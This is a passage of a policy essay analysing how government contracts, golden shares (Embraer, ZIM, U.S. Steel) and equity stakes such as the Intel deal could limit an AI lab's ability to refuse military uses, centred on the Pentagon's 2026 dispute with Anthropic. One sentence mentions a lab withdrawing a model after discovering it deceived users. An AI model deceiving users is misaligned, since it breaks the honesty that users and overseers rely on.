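Subcontractors are a harder case because contractors build Claude into the products they sell to the Pentagon, so the department could cancel its own contract and still depend on Claude. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the secretary could end reliance on Claude entirely instead of examining each contractor's use of it. The government's worry seems reasonable, and an order that kept Claude out of defense systems would have addressed it.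 The designation under the 2018 law does roughly that, but Trump's ban on Claude's use by every agency and Hegseth's order to contractors went much further.

The democratic argument also depends on what the law forbids. If Amodei is right about surveillance law, "lawful" uses include some that Congress has not yet considered, as well as those it has chosen to allow. The "any lawful use" policy itself was adopted by Hegseth in a memorandum, not by Congress.

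### Pressure that needs no contract

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. If Hegseth had used it as he threatened, the government would have been able to direct Anthropic without owning a share. He chose the designation instead. Lin noted that the two threats conflict, since one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treats it as a danger.

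It is unsettled whether the act could force a lab to supply a model on terms it does not offer anyone. An order would also face a technical obstacle, because Anthropic limits Claude partly by contract and partly by training, and cancelling the contract terms would not change how the model behaves. To remove the trained-in limits, a government would have to order Anthropic to train a new model, which is a much larger demand than early delivery of an existing product.

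The government has also used its control over where and when labs can sell. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic models, and OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither kind of pressure depends on a government contract, so a lab cannot escape it by giving up military work. Export controls can reduce a lab's foreign revenue, making the lab more dependent on government business. A delay can cost a lab sales while rivals release their own models.

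Delays can also support a lab's own safety commitments, for example when a government asks it to hold back a model until someone has tested it. But a lab waiting for permission to release its most valuable product has a strong reason not to quarrel with the same government over a military contract, even if nobody mentions a connection.

### What the other labs accepted

Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, so OpenAI, Google and xAI face the same demand whenever they sell to the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its limits come largely from existing law and OpenAI's technical control, while Anthropic wanted a ban that applied even to uses the law did not address.

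In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, and outsiders cannot easily test his claim because the filters work inside classified systems.

For Google and xAI, the court record contains only Hegseth's remark that the company's competitors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He said this during a negotiation, when he had reason to make Anthropic look isolated. Some employees of OpenAI and Google did share the concerns, and they filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case in their personal capacities.

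Competitors matter because Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the Pentagon from getting a capable model. If another lab accepts the terms, the refusal changes which lab does the work and what limits that lab can enforce. Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement suggests that the designation may also make the next lab less willing to refuse.

### Which of the five conditions held

The authority to say no held most clearly of the five things a refusal depends on. Amodei refused in the company's name two days after a cabinet secretary's ultimatum, and the refusal stood. The government had no vote to cast against him and no director taking part in the company's decision.

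Anthropic had enough money to do without the Pentagon's business, but losing it was expensive. The Pentagon canceled its contracts, and Anthropic, a party to the lawsuit, estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. The government pointed to news reports of Anthropic's growth in April and June, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction had already limited the damage by then.

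That injunction came 27 days after Trump's post and probably helped the company's finances as much as its own revenue did. A smaller lab, or one that was about to raise money when the order to contractors came out, might not have survived long enough to benefit. The legal protection was also incomplete, since the California ruling removed the widest penalties but the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. And it depended on Anthropic's constitutional rights as a private company, which a partly state-owned lab might not be able to claim in the same way.

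Anthropic had little technical control over how the Pentagon used Claude. Throughout the 180-day removal period, the Pentagon could still run Claude on its own systems, where Anthropic could not monitor or block its use. Anthropic's remaining control was over versions it had not yet trained.

The last condition, rules that the next management cannot easily undo, faced only a partial test. The two bans survived, but Anthropic had given up most of its other restrictions on Pentagon use before the ultimatum. The bans were also part of usage policies and contracts, which are easier to change than a charter.

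In February 2026 the government could threaten Anthropic, stop buying from it and frighten its customers, but it could not replace the people who were refusing. Of the conditions that allowed the refusal, this one held best, and state ownership would affect it most directly. A large enough block of voting shares would let the government replace those people.

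## What powers have golden shares given states, and how were they used?

The holder of a golden share usually cannot replace company leaders who refuse a contract, so its power depends on which decisions it can veto. In British utilities, golden shares mainly prevented takeovers. In Brazil, Israel and the United States, they also keep companies from ending work that the state depends on, which matters more for a lab that wants to stop serving a military customer.

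### Keeping buyers out

After Britain privatized its water and electricity companies, it kept golden shares that capped any one shareholder at 15% of the votes. In the 1,000-vote company, that would limit a buyer to 150 votes, too few to choose the board.

When the caps expired, buyers acquired all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies within two years, and shareholders received significant premiums. This account comes from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), based on a 2005 study by the consultancy Oxera for the European Commission. The caps had kept the companies independent, partly at their shareholders' expense.

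These caps could block a buyer but could not direct a company. They protected managers from a new owner, though not from the government. A similar cap could help a lab refuse, because an investor who wanted more military revenue could not buy enough votes to replace the directors. But the lab would not control how long the cap lasted. Britain gave up its golden shares in water and electricity companies, which regulators already supervised. Defense has been different, and *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) mentions a British golden share in the arms maker BAE Systems and a French one in the defense company Thales.

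In 2025, Austal, Australia's largest defense exporter, proposed a golden share in its business. The arrangement gives the Australian government information and veto rights over Austal's defense shipbuilding subsidiary, as well as a call option (a right to buy) that it can use if control of the company changes. ECGI considers this protection for the company rather than state intrusion.

The shield suits Austal partly because its main interest here is avoiding unwelcome owners, which the government also wants. A lab in a dispute over surveillance would not share the government's interest in this way. The call option would also be a risk for a lab. If a buyer triggered it, the government could buy the lab's defense business and gain the right to set its terms of use, rather than only block decisions.

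### Embraer's military vetoes

Brazil's share in the aircraft maker Embraer is closer to a lab's situation, because some of its vetoes concern military products. The by-laws reproduced in Embraer's *Golden Share* let the government veto changes to the company's name, purpose, logo and control. They also give it three vetoes over military work:

- the creation of military programs, or changes to them, "involving the Federative Republic of Brazil or otherwise"
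- technological training of outsiders in connection with those programs
- ending the supply of spare parts for military aircraft

The words "or otherwise" extend the veto to programs beyond Brazil's own forces. Brazil can stop Embraer from starting a program for another country, though it cannot order the company to start one. A state with the same power over a lab could keep it out of foreign defense work. The state could also stop the lab from adding a restriction to an existing program, since that would change the program.

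The spare-parts veto, by contrast, protects the customer's supply, and its wording does not limit it to Brazilian aircraft. An air force that cannot get parts eventually has to ground its planes, so without the veto Embraer could ground a customer's fleet by cutting off supply.

The procedure gives Embraer some protection. The board first approves the decision, and the chairman then notifies the Ministry of Finance and the director elected by the government, who have 30 days to respond. If the government's director does not answer, the board can confirm its decision. If shareholders must also approve it, the government has a second chance to use its veto at their meeting.

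When Boeing discussed a combination with Embraer in late 2017, Brazil's government, which held a golden share in Embraer, threatened to block any takeover. President Michel Temer said the government would veto a transfer of control but welcomed investment, according to AVweb's *Brazil Blocks Embraer Takeover*. Officials feared that Washington would get the final say over Brazilian defense programs and over technology developed in Brazil, including satellite and air-traffic control systems, according to the Oman Observer's *Boeing willing to preserve Brazil’s ‘golden share’ in Embraer deal*. Boeing was prepared to leave the golden share in place. Embraer's New York shares rose 22% after news of the talks.

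In that dispute the share protected both Brazil's military supply and Embraer's independence from a foreign owner. The two aims would conflict only if Embraer itself wanted to drop a military customer, in which case the by-laws would favor supply.

### ZIM and the emergency fleet

Israel's government sold its stake in ZIM, a container shipping line, in 2004 but kept a Special State Share, which carries no ordinary votes and no claim on profits. According to ZIM's annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*), one purpose of the share is to let the state "effectively access a minimal fleet" in an emergency or for national security.

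With some exceptions, ZIM must own at least 11 seaworthy ships, including three that can carry general cargo. A sale that breaches this rule is invalid unless the state approved it in advance. The chief executive, the chair and most directors must be Israeli citizens. Mergers and shareholdings of 35% or more also require the state's consent.

None of the key terms in the report lets the government order a ship to sail. The share keeps the ships in existence and under Israeli management, but an order to use them would need another legal basis, such as a contract or an emergency law. A comparable share in a lab might require it to keep a capable model, or a minimum amount of computing capacity, available for national emergencies, but that requirement would not settle what the state could do with either.

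In February 2026, the German shipping company Hapag-Lloyd and the Israeli private equity fund FIMI agreed to buy ZIM for about $4.2 billion. Hapag-Lloyd would take the international business, and FIMI would run an Israeli company. The price was $35 a share, 58% above the previous market price, according to the German broadcaster DW. ZIM's shareholders approved the sale by a large majority, but it still needed the Israeli state's approval.

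When Hapag-Lloyd and the Danish line Maersk first showed interest in ZIM, Israel's Government Companies Authority, which enforces the state's rights, formally warned ZIM's chairman in a letter about sales of more than 24% of the shares, CTech reported. After the deal was announced, ZIM's workers and Defense Minister Israel Katz argued that it would hand the country's shipping to foreigners.

Globes' *Can the ZIM deal be salvaged?* (2026) reports that the Finance Ministry objected because it feared that state funds from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which own about 12.3% and 10.2% of Hapag-Lloyd, could use their influence against Israel in a crisis. The ministry also thought the new Israeli company would depend on Hapag-Lloyd for ports and containers. In late September the Government Companies Authority ended its review of the plan. The buyers can submit a new plan, and their agreement gives them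 until June 2027.

The buyers offered several concessions to get consent. Scheer reported in *Hapag-Lloyd plans improvements to $4.2 billion bid for Israel's ZIM* that they proposed requiring foreign investors to notify the government before buying 10% of the company, down from the current 24%. FIMI promised not to list the Israeli business on a foreign exchange. At the request of Israeli authorities, the buyers also agreed to strengthen shipping links with Asia.

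The share's key terms don't give Israel the right to demand a route to Asia, but Israel could ask for one because the buyers needed its approval for something else. Meeting the written requirements was not enough by itself to win consent, since FIMI's company would have had 16 ships, more than the share's minimum of 11. A lab that needed approval for a merger or a large investment could likewise receive requests about its usage policy.

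Israel's discretion has a limit. If an investor wants between 24% and 35% of ZIM, the state has 30 days to object and must give reasons, and the investor can challenge the objection in court. The same rights to reasons and court review would matter to an AI lab if the state were both its owner and its customer.

### The U.S. Steel share

The US government acquired its first golden share in June 2025. Japan's Nippon Steel had agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. President Joe Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign acquisitions for national security risks. President Donald Trump ordered a new review and approved the deal on June 13, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S.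 Steel by 2028, and the government received the golden share, a single share of Class G preferred stock.

The share pays no dividends, and the government cannot transfer it. It gives the government the right to appoint and remove one director. According to Friedman and colleagues, the government can also block:

- cuts to the promised investment
- a change of the company's name, headquarters or country of incorporation
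- transfers of production or jobs out of the United States
- large acquisitions of competing American businesses
- certain decisions about closing or idling American plants, trade, labor and foreign sourcing

U.S. Steel's charter, as quoted in The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, makes a listed decision taken without consent "null and void" from the start. The decision would therefore have no legal force, rather than only exposing U.S. Steel to a claim for damages.

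At first, some observers paid more attention to the board seat. One lawyer told S&P Global that he understood the share to be just a "hook to get the director". But the government threatened a veto before it had publicly named a director.

#### Who holds the share

The charter names Trump personally. While he is president, the listed decisions need written consent from him or someone he designates, according to Spotlight PA (2025). At any other time, they need consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. Under that wording, a decision cannot go ahead without a reply, whereas Embraer can proceed if Brazil's director does not respond.

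A White House official gave a different account of what happens after Trump, telling CNBC that future presidents could use the vetoes themselves or choose someone to do so (reposted by Newsio, 2025). The charter does not mention future presidents. Nobody has had to resolve this difference yet, but it affects whether a later president could act alone or would have to work through two departments.

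On November 20, 2025, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump wrote that he holds the golden share. He chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to use its vetoes and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. Unless Trump directs otherwise, both lose these roles if they leave the government. U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel had described the board seat as one for an independent director. As a government lawyer, Shapiro may be independent of the companies but not of the state. An AI lab's director would need independence from the state in a dispute with the Pentagon.

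The company also has a Government Security Committee of three independent directors, which reports to both the board and the US government, supervises compliance with the agreement and approves important decisions on trade measures.

The share has no end date, but some of the protections do. The ban on closing Granite City Works, a plant in southern Illinois, expires in 2027, and the protections for U.S. Steel's other plants last until 2035.

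### The Granite City plant

Less than three months after the deal closed, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City and concentrate the work in Pennsylvania and Indiana. The plant had not made raw steel since 2023, when the company idled its last working blast furnace there. U.S. Steel promised not to lay off the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told U.S. Steel that Trump would use the golden share. On September 19 the company reversed its decision and said it would keep sending slabs to the plant "indefinitely". The Wall Street Journal first reported the government's role (Paoli, 2025). The White House confirmed it three days after the reversal, crediting "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Associated Press, *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing*, 2025).

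U.S. Steel said only that it had "found a solution" and would not discuss the White House's claim. The United Steelworkers union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of Nippon Steel's commitments, which U.S. Steel denied. Union pressure may have contributed, but the government's account is the most likely explanation because U.S. Steel gave no commercial reason for changing its mind within weeks.

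The *Harvard Law Review* article *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* describes the episode as an exercise of the veto and reports that 800 employees would soon have been out of work, contrary to the company's promise. But the White House's own statements describe a threat. A threat is harder to challenge than a veto because it need not come with written reasons and may leave a court with no formal decision to review. The public might have known only that the company had found a solution if the White House had kept quiet.

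### How a veto over stopping becomes an order to continue

A veto preserves whatever the company is already doing. Granite City was processing slabs, so when the government blocked the decision to stop, U.S. Steel had to keep supplying and running a line it had wanted to shut down, even though no official had issued a production order.

A veto over idling could not restart the blast furnaces at the same plant, because U.S. Steel had idled one in 2019 and the other in 2023, before the share existed. The government would have needed the power to order a restart.

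Under such a veto, a company that has never served military customers can therefore keep refusing them, but one that already does may be unable to stop. A lab subject to such a share would have to make its most important decision before signing its first military contract, when it knows least about how the customer will use the model.

A company could still respond to a veto by doing the work badly, such as by keeping a plant open but not maintaining it, or by supplying spare parts slowly and at a high price. The U.S. Steel agreement addresses part of this problem. Nippon Steel cannot cut its promised investment without consent, and U.S. Steel must keep enough capacity to meet American demand from its American plants. Together with the veto over idling plants, these terms come close to a power to direct the company, at least for work it already does.

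The *Harvard Law Review* article approves of this result, arguing that when the government uses its veto, it makes a business put the national interest before its own. It also counts the veto's flexibility as an advantage over a fixed rule, because a company can try to persuade the government not to object. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, whom the article cites, considers the government's means of enforcement relatively weak, but the government did not need to enforce anything at Granite City.

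The argument for putting the national interest first is stronger for steel than for surveillance. Nobody disputed that processing steel in Illinois was legitimate, and the company objected that it did not make business sense. When a lab refuses to help with mass surveillance, the dispute is about whether the use serves the public at all, and a veto lets whoever holds the share decide.

Defenders of the U.S. Steel share also point out that the government can obtain one through CFIUS only if the company agrees. But U.S. Steel agreed when the alternative was losing a $14.9 billion sale. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a foreign acquisition threatens national security, although companies can challenge the terms, including on constitutional grounds. A lab seeking approval for a foreign buyer would be in a similar position. CFIUS works under a section of the Defense Production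 Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, but that section covers foreign acquisitions and would not by itself apply to a lab with no foreign investor.

### A lab that wants to withdraw its model

Suppose a lab supplies a model to a defense ministry under a contract that bans mass domestic surveillance. The state also holds a golden share in the lab, with vetoes copied from the golden shares in Embraer, ZIM and U.S. Steel. The lab learns that the ministry is using the model to build profiles of ordinary citizens, and the ministry insists that this is lawful.

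| What the lab wants to do | Veto that might apply | Can it act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| End the contract | Ending military supply, as at Embraer | No |
| Suspend access while it investigates | Idling, as at U.S. Steel | Only if a pause does not count as idling |
| Add a stricter ban | Changing a military program, as at Embraer | No |
| Sell its defense business | Breaking up the company, as at ZIM | No |
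| Decline a new military program | None | Yes |

The surveillance ban would remain in the contract unchanged, since none of these vetoes lets the state delete it, but the ministry might ignore it. A lab mostly enforces such a ban by threatening to leave. Without that threat, it could complain, or sue for breach of contract and try to prove what happened inside a classified system.

The lab would also need permission from the government it was complaining about. If the share followed the U.S. Steel model, the president or an official he chose would decide whether the lab could stop serving the Defense Department. A termination notice sent without consent would have no legal effect, and an engineer who cut off access anyway might put the lab in breach of contract.

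The effect would depend on who runs the model. OpenAI can block requests itself, so a ministry with a veto over interrupting supply might argue that a filter refusing a whole category of requests has stopped part of the service. Anthropic's influence lies in future versions. A veto like Embraer's, applied to model updates instead of spare parts, would oblige the company to keep delivering them. It could still train the next version to decline surveillance requests, unless the state treated that as a change to a military program.

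Safety commitments could suffer in the same way. A lab might want to withdraw a model after discovering that it deceived users or had been stolen. The government would often agree, since it does not want a defective product. They would conflict over a model that the lab considers too dangerous to keep in service but the military considers worth the risk. If the government could veto the withdrawal, the military's judgment would prevail.

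Such a share would not have solved the Pentagon's problem with Anthropic in February 2026, because the power to veto a halt in supply would not have let the government remove the two bans. The government would have had to bargain by withholding consent to something else Anthropic needed, as Israel did with ZIM's buyers.

Governments have a good reason to want continuity, because a military that has built a model into its operations cannot safely lose it overnight. But the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products suggests it thought it could manage without them after a few months. A required notice period of that length would address most of this concern, while a veto with no end date could keep a lab in military service for as long as the state wanted.

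## Does a stake without votes change what a company will refuse?

OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake came with no known veto, and 5% of the votes would decide very little. Any influence over a lab's refusals would have to come informally, through regular meetings with officials, help in finding customers, and a chief executive's wish to stay on good terms with a large shareholder. The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is the best case for studying these channels. The government has owned about 10% of Intel since August 2025 while also funding the company and setting trade rules that affect it, and a shareholder's lawsuit has made public some private conversations between the two.

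### What the government got

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the securities filing that announced the deal, reports that Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department for $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 a share. The government took no board seat. Most of the money was CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for defense and intelligence agencies.

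Two side terms matter more for refusals than the shares do. The first concerns the Secure Enclave money. An escrow account holds 158.7 million of the shares and releases them to the government as the government pays Intel. If any payments are still outstanding when Intel's eligibility ends, for whatever reason, the government receives half of the shares left in escrow without paying for them, and Intel cancels the rest. If Intel had left the program before the first payment, it would have given away about 79 million shares, worth $1.6 billion at the deal's price.

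The second is a warrant, a right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. The government can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the factories that make chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. The government's original shares were worth about $24 billion in early November (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*), or roughly $55 each. At that price, the warrant would let the government buy $13 billion of stock for less than $5 billion.

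Neither term forbids anything, but each penalizes leaving. A lab could agree to a similar term, such as a warrant that takes effect if the lab ends its defense work, and still describe its government shareholder as passive.

### When a silent shareholder may vote

Three days before the government's deal with Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the government would hold non-voting shares and so could not meddle in Intel's business, according to Fortune (2025). The government instead received ordinary shares with votes and promised to cast them as Intel's board recommends. But it may vote as it likes on any proposal that would breach the deal or make it harder for Intel to comply, or that would end or seriously damage the government's relationship with Intel.

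The last exception would cover many of the votes that matter to a lab. Suppose the lab's board wanted to protect its ban on mass domestic surveillance by writing it into the charter, which takes a shareholder vote. If the Pentagon had already said that it would drop any supplier with such a ban, the government could argue that the amendment would damage the relationship, and vote against it. If the company had 1,000 votes and the government held 9.9% of them, it would have 99. It could not block the amendment alone, but the board would need 501 of the other 901 votes, or about 56%.

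In ordinary board elections the promise works the other way, because the government must support the sitting directors, so a rival slate would need about 56% of the other votes. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, a lawsuit against Intel's board and the Commerce Department, Intel shareholder Richard Paisner (2026) argues that the directors took 9.9% of the votes for themselves when they could have issued non-voting stock. *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (Tierney, 2025) criticizes the same clause from the taxpayers' side, because it silences them after making them the largest shareholder.

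The clause could protect a lab that refuses a military use. If investors tried to replace the directors over lost Pentagon revenue, the government would have to vote for the directors who had refused its request, unless it could persuade a court that the exception covered the election itself.

Congress could still turn the government's passive stake in Intel into an active one, because the Commerce Department may amend the agreement without Intel's consent to comply with later federal statutes. Intel also warned its investors that no other agency had made any promise, and that enforcing a contract against the government is uncertain. A lab with the same agreement would have the Commerce Department's promise about how it would vote its shares, but no promise from the Pentagon.

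### The phone calls

On August 7, 2025, President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign because of reports that Tan had invested in Chinese technology companies (NPR, 2025). Tan went to the White House four days later, and Trump then called him a "success".

Later that month David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer whom Trump would appoint to U.S. Steel's board in November, called Intel's chief financial officer about the shares. According to Intel's notes of the call, Shapiro told him not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (quoted from WIRED's report on the court documents in Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Shapiro accepted that the board could say no, but said a rejection would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to consider how the administration's goodwill could help it, for example with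 customers. The board's minutes show it found the proposed terms unattractive, but two days later it approved the deal.

Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge will hear the case on December 10. Whoever wins, Shapiro's message about customers shows how an official can press a company without ordering it to do anything.

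All of this happened before the government owned any Intel shares, so the shares cannot explain it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is another reason not to credit ownership with too much. *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* (Rosciglione, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump publicly urged Nvidia's board to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive, and that Huang soon had the job back. Trump's request may not have decided the matter, but he was able to make it even though the government had no stake in Nvidia like the one in Intel.

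### What changed once the government was an owner

Since the deal, Tan has traveled to Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials, and he calls Lutnick regularly to report on customers and progress. Intel's chief financial officer briefs the department's senior chip official every quarter. These details come from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which Long Yue (龙玥) summarized for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Officials have also been pushing Intel to expand a plant in New Mexico. The government is getting roughly what a director would get, though it has no board seat and its officials owe no duty to the company.

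Trump and Lutnick sought customers for Intel. They asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to have Intel make some of Apple's chips while Apple was asking for relief from a planned 100% tariff on chips. iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production* (2026) describes this pressure. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple had agreed, and Intel's shares rose (Wheatley, 2026, *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel*). On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby cited a New York Times account of Lutnick asking other technology leaders, including Elon Musk, to keep Intel in mind when they needed chips.

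The talks with Apple took place around the same time as the share deal, so the administration might have promoted Intel without owning any of it. Ownership gives the administration a reason to keep promoting Intel and a public justification for doing so.

A lab with the same kind of help would have more to lose from a refusal. If officials had steered several large customers toward it, the chief executive would know that those customers might leave after a quarrel with the Pentagon, even if nobody made a threat. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this objection to the Intel deal, arguing that a company in that position starts to decide by "what's best for politics".

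The government could also sell its stake. Its agreement with Intel has allowed this since August 2026, through large public offerings. On the same podcast, Rebecca Patterson pointed out that a sale would send a signal and push the price down. Announcing a sale during a dispute could seriously damage a lab that was about to raise money. The government would lose too, because the lower price would reduce what it got for its shares.

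The only way a stake might help a lab refuse is by providing money. Intel's executives have said that without the government's cash, and the investments from Nvidia and SoftBank that followed, they would have had to cut capital spending sharply. But Tan said "I don't need the grant" in a video that the Commerce Department published, according to Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025). OpenAI, however, would be giving its shares away, so its deal would include the monthly visits but no cash.

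No known dispute has yet tested what Intel would do if the government wanted something the company strongly opposed. There is evidence of closeness and favors between the two, the kind of relationship in which a company might defer, but no known case of Intel abandoning a refusal.

### One government in three roles

The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' legal liability, lists the roles the government now has at Intel: regulator, grant provider, defense customer and shareholder. A customer wants low prices and few restrictions, while a shareholder wants high profits. A regulator should want none of these and should treat the company the same as its competitors.

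A defense ministry that asks a lab to drop a ban wants the lab to agree. But if the government also owns shares in the lab and thought only as an investor, it would often want the lab to refuse. Suppose it holds a 5% stake in a lab worth $852 billion, as OpenAI was in March, and the contract is worth $200 million, the size of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. If the whole contract were profit, the government's share would be $10 million. If accepting the work drove away enough other customers to reduce the lab's value by just 1%, the government would lose $426 million.

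A stake would also give the government a reason to hesitate before punishing the lab, because a reprisal that took 10% off the lab's value would cost the government's own fund more than $4 billion. But the official who orders the reprisal does not run the fund. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, while the Pentagon decides whom to exclude from defense work, and a loss on Commerce's shares does not reduce the Pentagon's budget. Only the White House directs both departments, and it joined in punishing Anthropic in February 2026.

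Putting both roles in one department would not obviously help. The Pentagon is the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, with a 15% stake, and is funding the company's expansion into magnets, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America, Incorporated*. Guided missiles need rare earths, and a department responsible for securing them will probably judge the company by whether the supply arrives.

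Lutnick has gone further and treated dependence on government business as a reason for ownership. Asked about stakes in defense companies, he said that Lockheed Martin was "basically an arm of the US government" (Bloomberg Government, *Lutnick Suggests Looking at Defense Sector After Intel Deal*, 2025). By that reasoning, the more military work a lab accepts, the stronger the government's claim to a share of the lab.

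Even a stake without votes may put off foreign customers. Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that having the government as a major shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions. Quartz calls the equivalent risk for AI labs "the Huawei problem in reverse". The US government told its allies not to trust Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, because it was too close to the Chinese government, and allies could now have the same doubts about a lab that the US government partly owns. A lab that lost foreign customers this way would depend more on US government contracts and find it harder to refuse one.

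### When the state needs the share price

Influence can also run from the company to the state. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) criticizes the senator's plan despite its title, and argues that a government that owns part of the AI industry gains when the industry grows. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion, so would the value of the public's stake in it, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as keenly as any private investor. The government would then have a reason to weaken regulations, discourage competition and promote AI even where it is a bad idea.

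Their main evidence is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns substantial stakes in oil companies. They think those stakes have not made the companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on the companies has held back its own climate policy. They also think American public pension funds show the same pattern, because the legal duty to earn returns overrides any wish to steer companies.

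The Norwegian comparison is weaker than it looks because the fund's money came from Norway's oil, so the country would depend on oil even if its fund had never bought an oil share. The fund also excludes some companies on ethical grounds. The pension funds are a closer match, since they hold small stakes in companies that their governments don't otherwise rely on.

The Intel deal is more direct evidence. In exchange for a financial stake, the government gave up its power to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants if Intel broke its commitments, as Tierney notes. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2025) website complained that the money came with no meaningful conditions. By mid-2026 Intel had cut around 15% of its workforce since the deal, Mallaby said, although job creation was one of the CHIPS Act's original goals.

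The government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion in June 2026 but had lost $37 billion in value by early November. In between, Intel's stock fell nearly 29% in a single day, and investors sued, accusing the company of hiding a slowdown in computer sales, according to The Straits Times' *Intel sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge* (2026). If the federal securities regulator took up the same complaint, any penalty would reduce the value of the government's own shares.

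Senator Elizabeth Warren has concluded that a government with a financial stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to go easy on safety regulation and to rescue the companies in a crisis. A lab's promise to withhold a dangerous model is easier to keep when a regulator would stop its rivals from releasing one. If the regulator relaxes, a lab that keeps its promise does so at its own expense while its rivals are freer to release such models.

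Sanders and Schneier would use separate policies for the two aims that a stake combines. To share the wealth, they prefer taxes, such as an excise on data centers' energy use or a charge on the tokens that models process. To influence companies' behavior, they propose a "public option" of AI models that public institutions build and run, so that private companies have to match them. Their example is Switzerland's Apertus, though they concede that it does not compete with the leading labs on performance.

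A ministry with its own capable public model would have less reason to fight a private lab over terms. It could also use that model for surveillance the lab had refused to support, so the safeguard would have to come from the law and from the people running the model.

Supporters of a fund can reply that annual dividends would give the public a reason to ask how the companies earned the money, since a scandal over surveillance would threaten people's income. But the payment has to be large enough for people to care. Alaska's dividend was about $1,000 a person last year, which people notice, while OpenAI's 5% would produce about $6. A large dividend also makes people pay attention to the size of the payment. A refusal that reduced it would cost every citizen money, while the harm from a surveillance contract might fall on a minority whom most of the other recipients never meet.

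### Equal stakes in rival labs

Altman wanted every leading American developer to give up the same share of its equity. The Commerce Department set a small precedent in quantum computing when it announced stakes in nine companies at once. A government that owned shares in several rivals would view a refusal by one of them differently than if it owned shares in that company alone.

Suppose two labs compete for a contract that would bring the winner $100 million in profit. If the government owns 5% of both, its share is $5 million whichever lab wins, so as an owner it loses nothing when one lab refuses and the other accepts. If it owns 5% of only one, it earns the $5 million only if that lab wins. Owning a stake in one lab, rather than equal stakes in both, therefore gives the government a slight reason to send that lab the work its rivals turn down.

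Equal stakes do not remove the pressure on a lab that refuses, which still loses the $100 million and knows that a competitor will probably take the work. But a common owner could lead the labs to decide together. If three labs each have an 80% chance of refusing a particular use and decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the ministry finds a willing supplier nearly half the time. The chance that at least one refuses is over 99%. If a common owner led them all to the same decision and each still had an 80% chance of refusing, the ministry would find a supplier only 20% of the time, but the chance that any lab refused would fall to 80%.

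Coordination would therefore make a refusal more effective, but also make it more likely that no lab refuses. That matters because a single refusal can expose a dispute the public would otherwise never hear about, as Anthropic's did. A common owner would also change how reluctant the labs are. If it wanted limits on surveillance, it could assure each lab that the others would insist on the same limits, which no lab can do for itself. An owner that wanted "any lawful use" clauses in every contract, as the Pentagon has since January 2026, could tell each lab that the rest had agreed.

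Without votes, the government would have to do this by talking to the labs. Regular briefings like Intel's would be enough if the same officials heard from every lab.

### Foreign state funds

Foreign governments have already invested in American labs through sovereign wealth funds. MGX of Abu Dhabi has bought into OpenAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC have bought into Anthropic. A foreign government can be an owner and a customer, but it cannot regulate an American lab in the United States or exclude it from the Pentagon's supply chain, so it has fewer ways than the US government to punish a refusal. Its main power is that it can decline to invest in the next funding round.

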